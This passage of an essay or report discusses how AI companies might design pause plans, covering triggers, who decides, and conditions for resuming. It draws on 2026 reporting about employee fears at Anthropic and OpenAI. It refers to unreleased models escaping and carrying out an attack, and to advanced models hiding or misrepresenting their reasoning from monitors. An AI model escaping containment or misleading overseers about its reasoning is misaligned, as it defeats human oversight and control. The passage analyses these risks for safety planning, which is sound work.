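Plans also have a drawback, because people who have learned a list of warning signs may stop looking for others. This may have happened at OpenAI when staff saw hacking in a hacking test and thought it normal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". A pause plan can allow for unlisted warning signs by including a general trigger, such as any serious behaviour that nobody can explain within two days.

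### The November debate over the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that by November, many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with them.

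Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The proposals are still worth comparing because they guard against different dangers. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it. It offers much less protection against a model escaping, since unreleased models carried out both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use may even become riskier if executives assume that not releasing a model is precaution enough.

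A company that stops training prevents new dangers from appearing in its next model, but its existing models keep running and its rivals keep training. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company committed to stopping at any particular point.

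### What a pause plan should name

A usable plan has to specify what triggers the pause, who decides, what people do in the meantime and what would let work resume. The last column of this table is an invented example.

| Part of the plan | What OpenAI announced in August | A more usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | A model reaches an outside system without permission, or nobody can explain serious misbehaviour within two days |
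| Decision-maker | No official named | The head of safety can start a pause; the chief executive and head of safety must both agree to end it |
| Work during the pause | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, smaller experiments | The same, with a team and a budget already assigned to each |
| Conditions for resuming | More evidence of alignment | The company has closed every known way out, and outside testers have spent two weeks failing to find another |

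The conditions for resuming are the hardest part to write. Suppose a company requires 300 trials without an escape attempt. A model that tries to escape in 1% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of passing, and would make about 10,000 attempts in a training run with a million similar trials.

Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the matter either. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it. In *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026), Abdullahi reports Pachocki's warning that developers may need to slow down partly because monitoring is becoming less reliable. The conditions should therefore include evidence that doesn't depend on the model being honest, such as proof that the training environment can contain a model that is trying to leave. If the company can't meet its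 conditions by the review date, the pause should continue.

A company also needs to decide what it will do if its rivals keep going. Altman has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with them, but Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The company's main plan should therefore be one it can carry out alone, with a joint pause as a branch that lawyers prepare well before anyone needs it.
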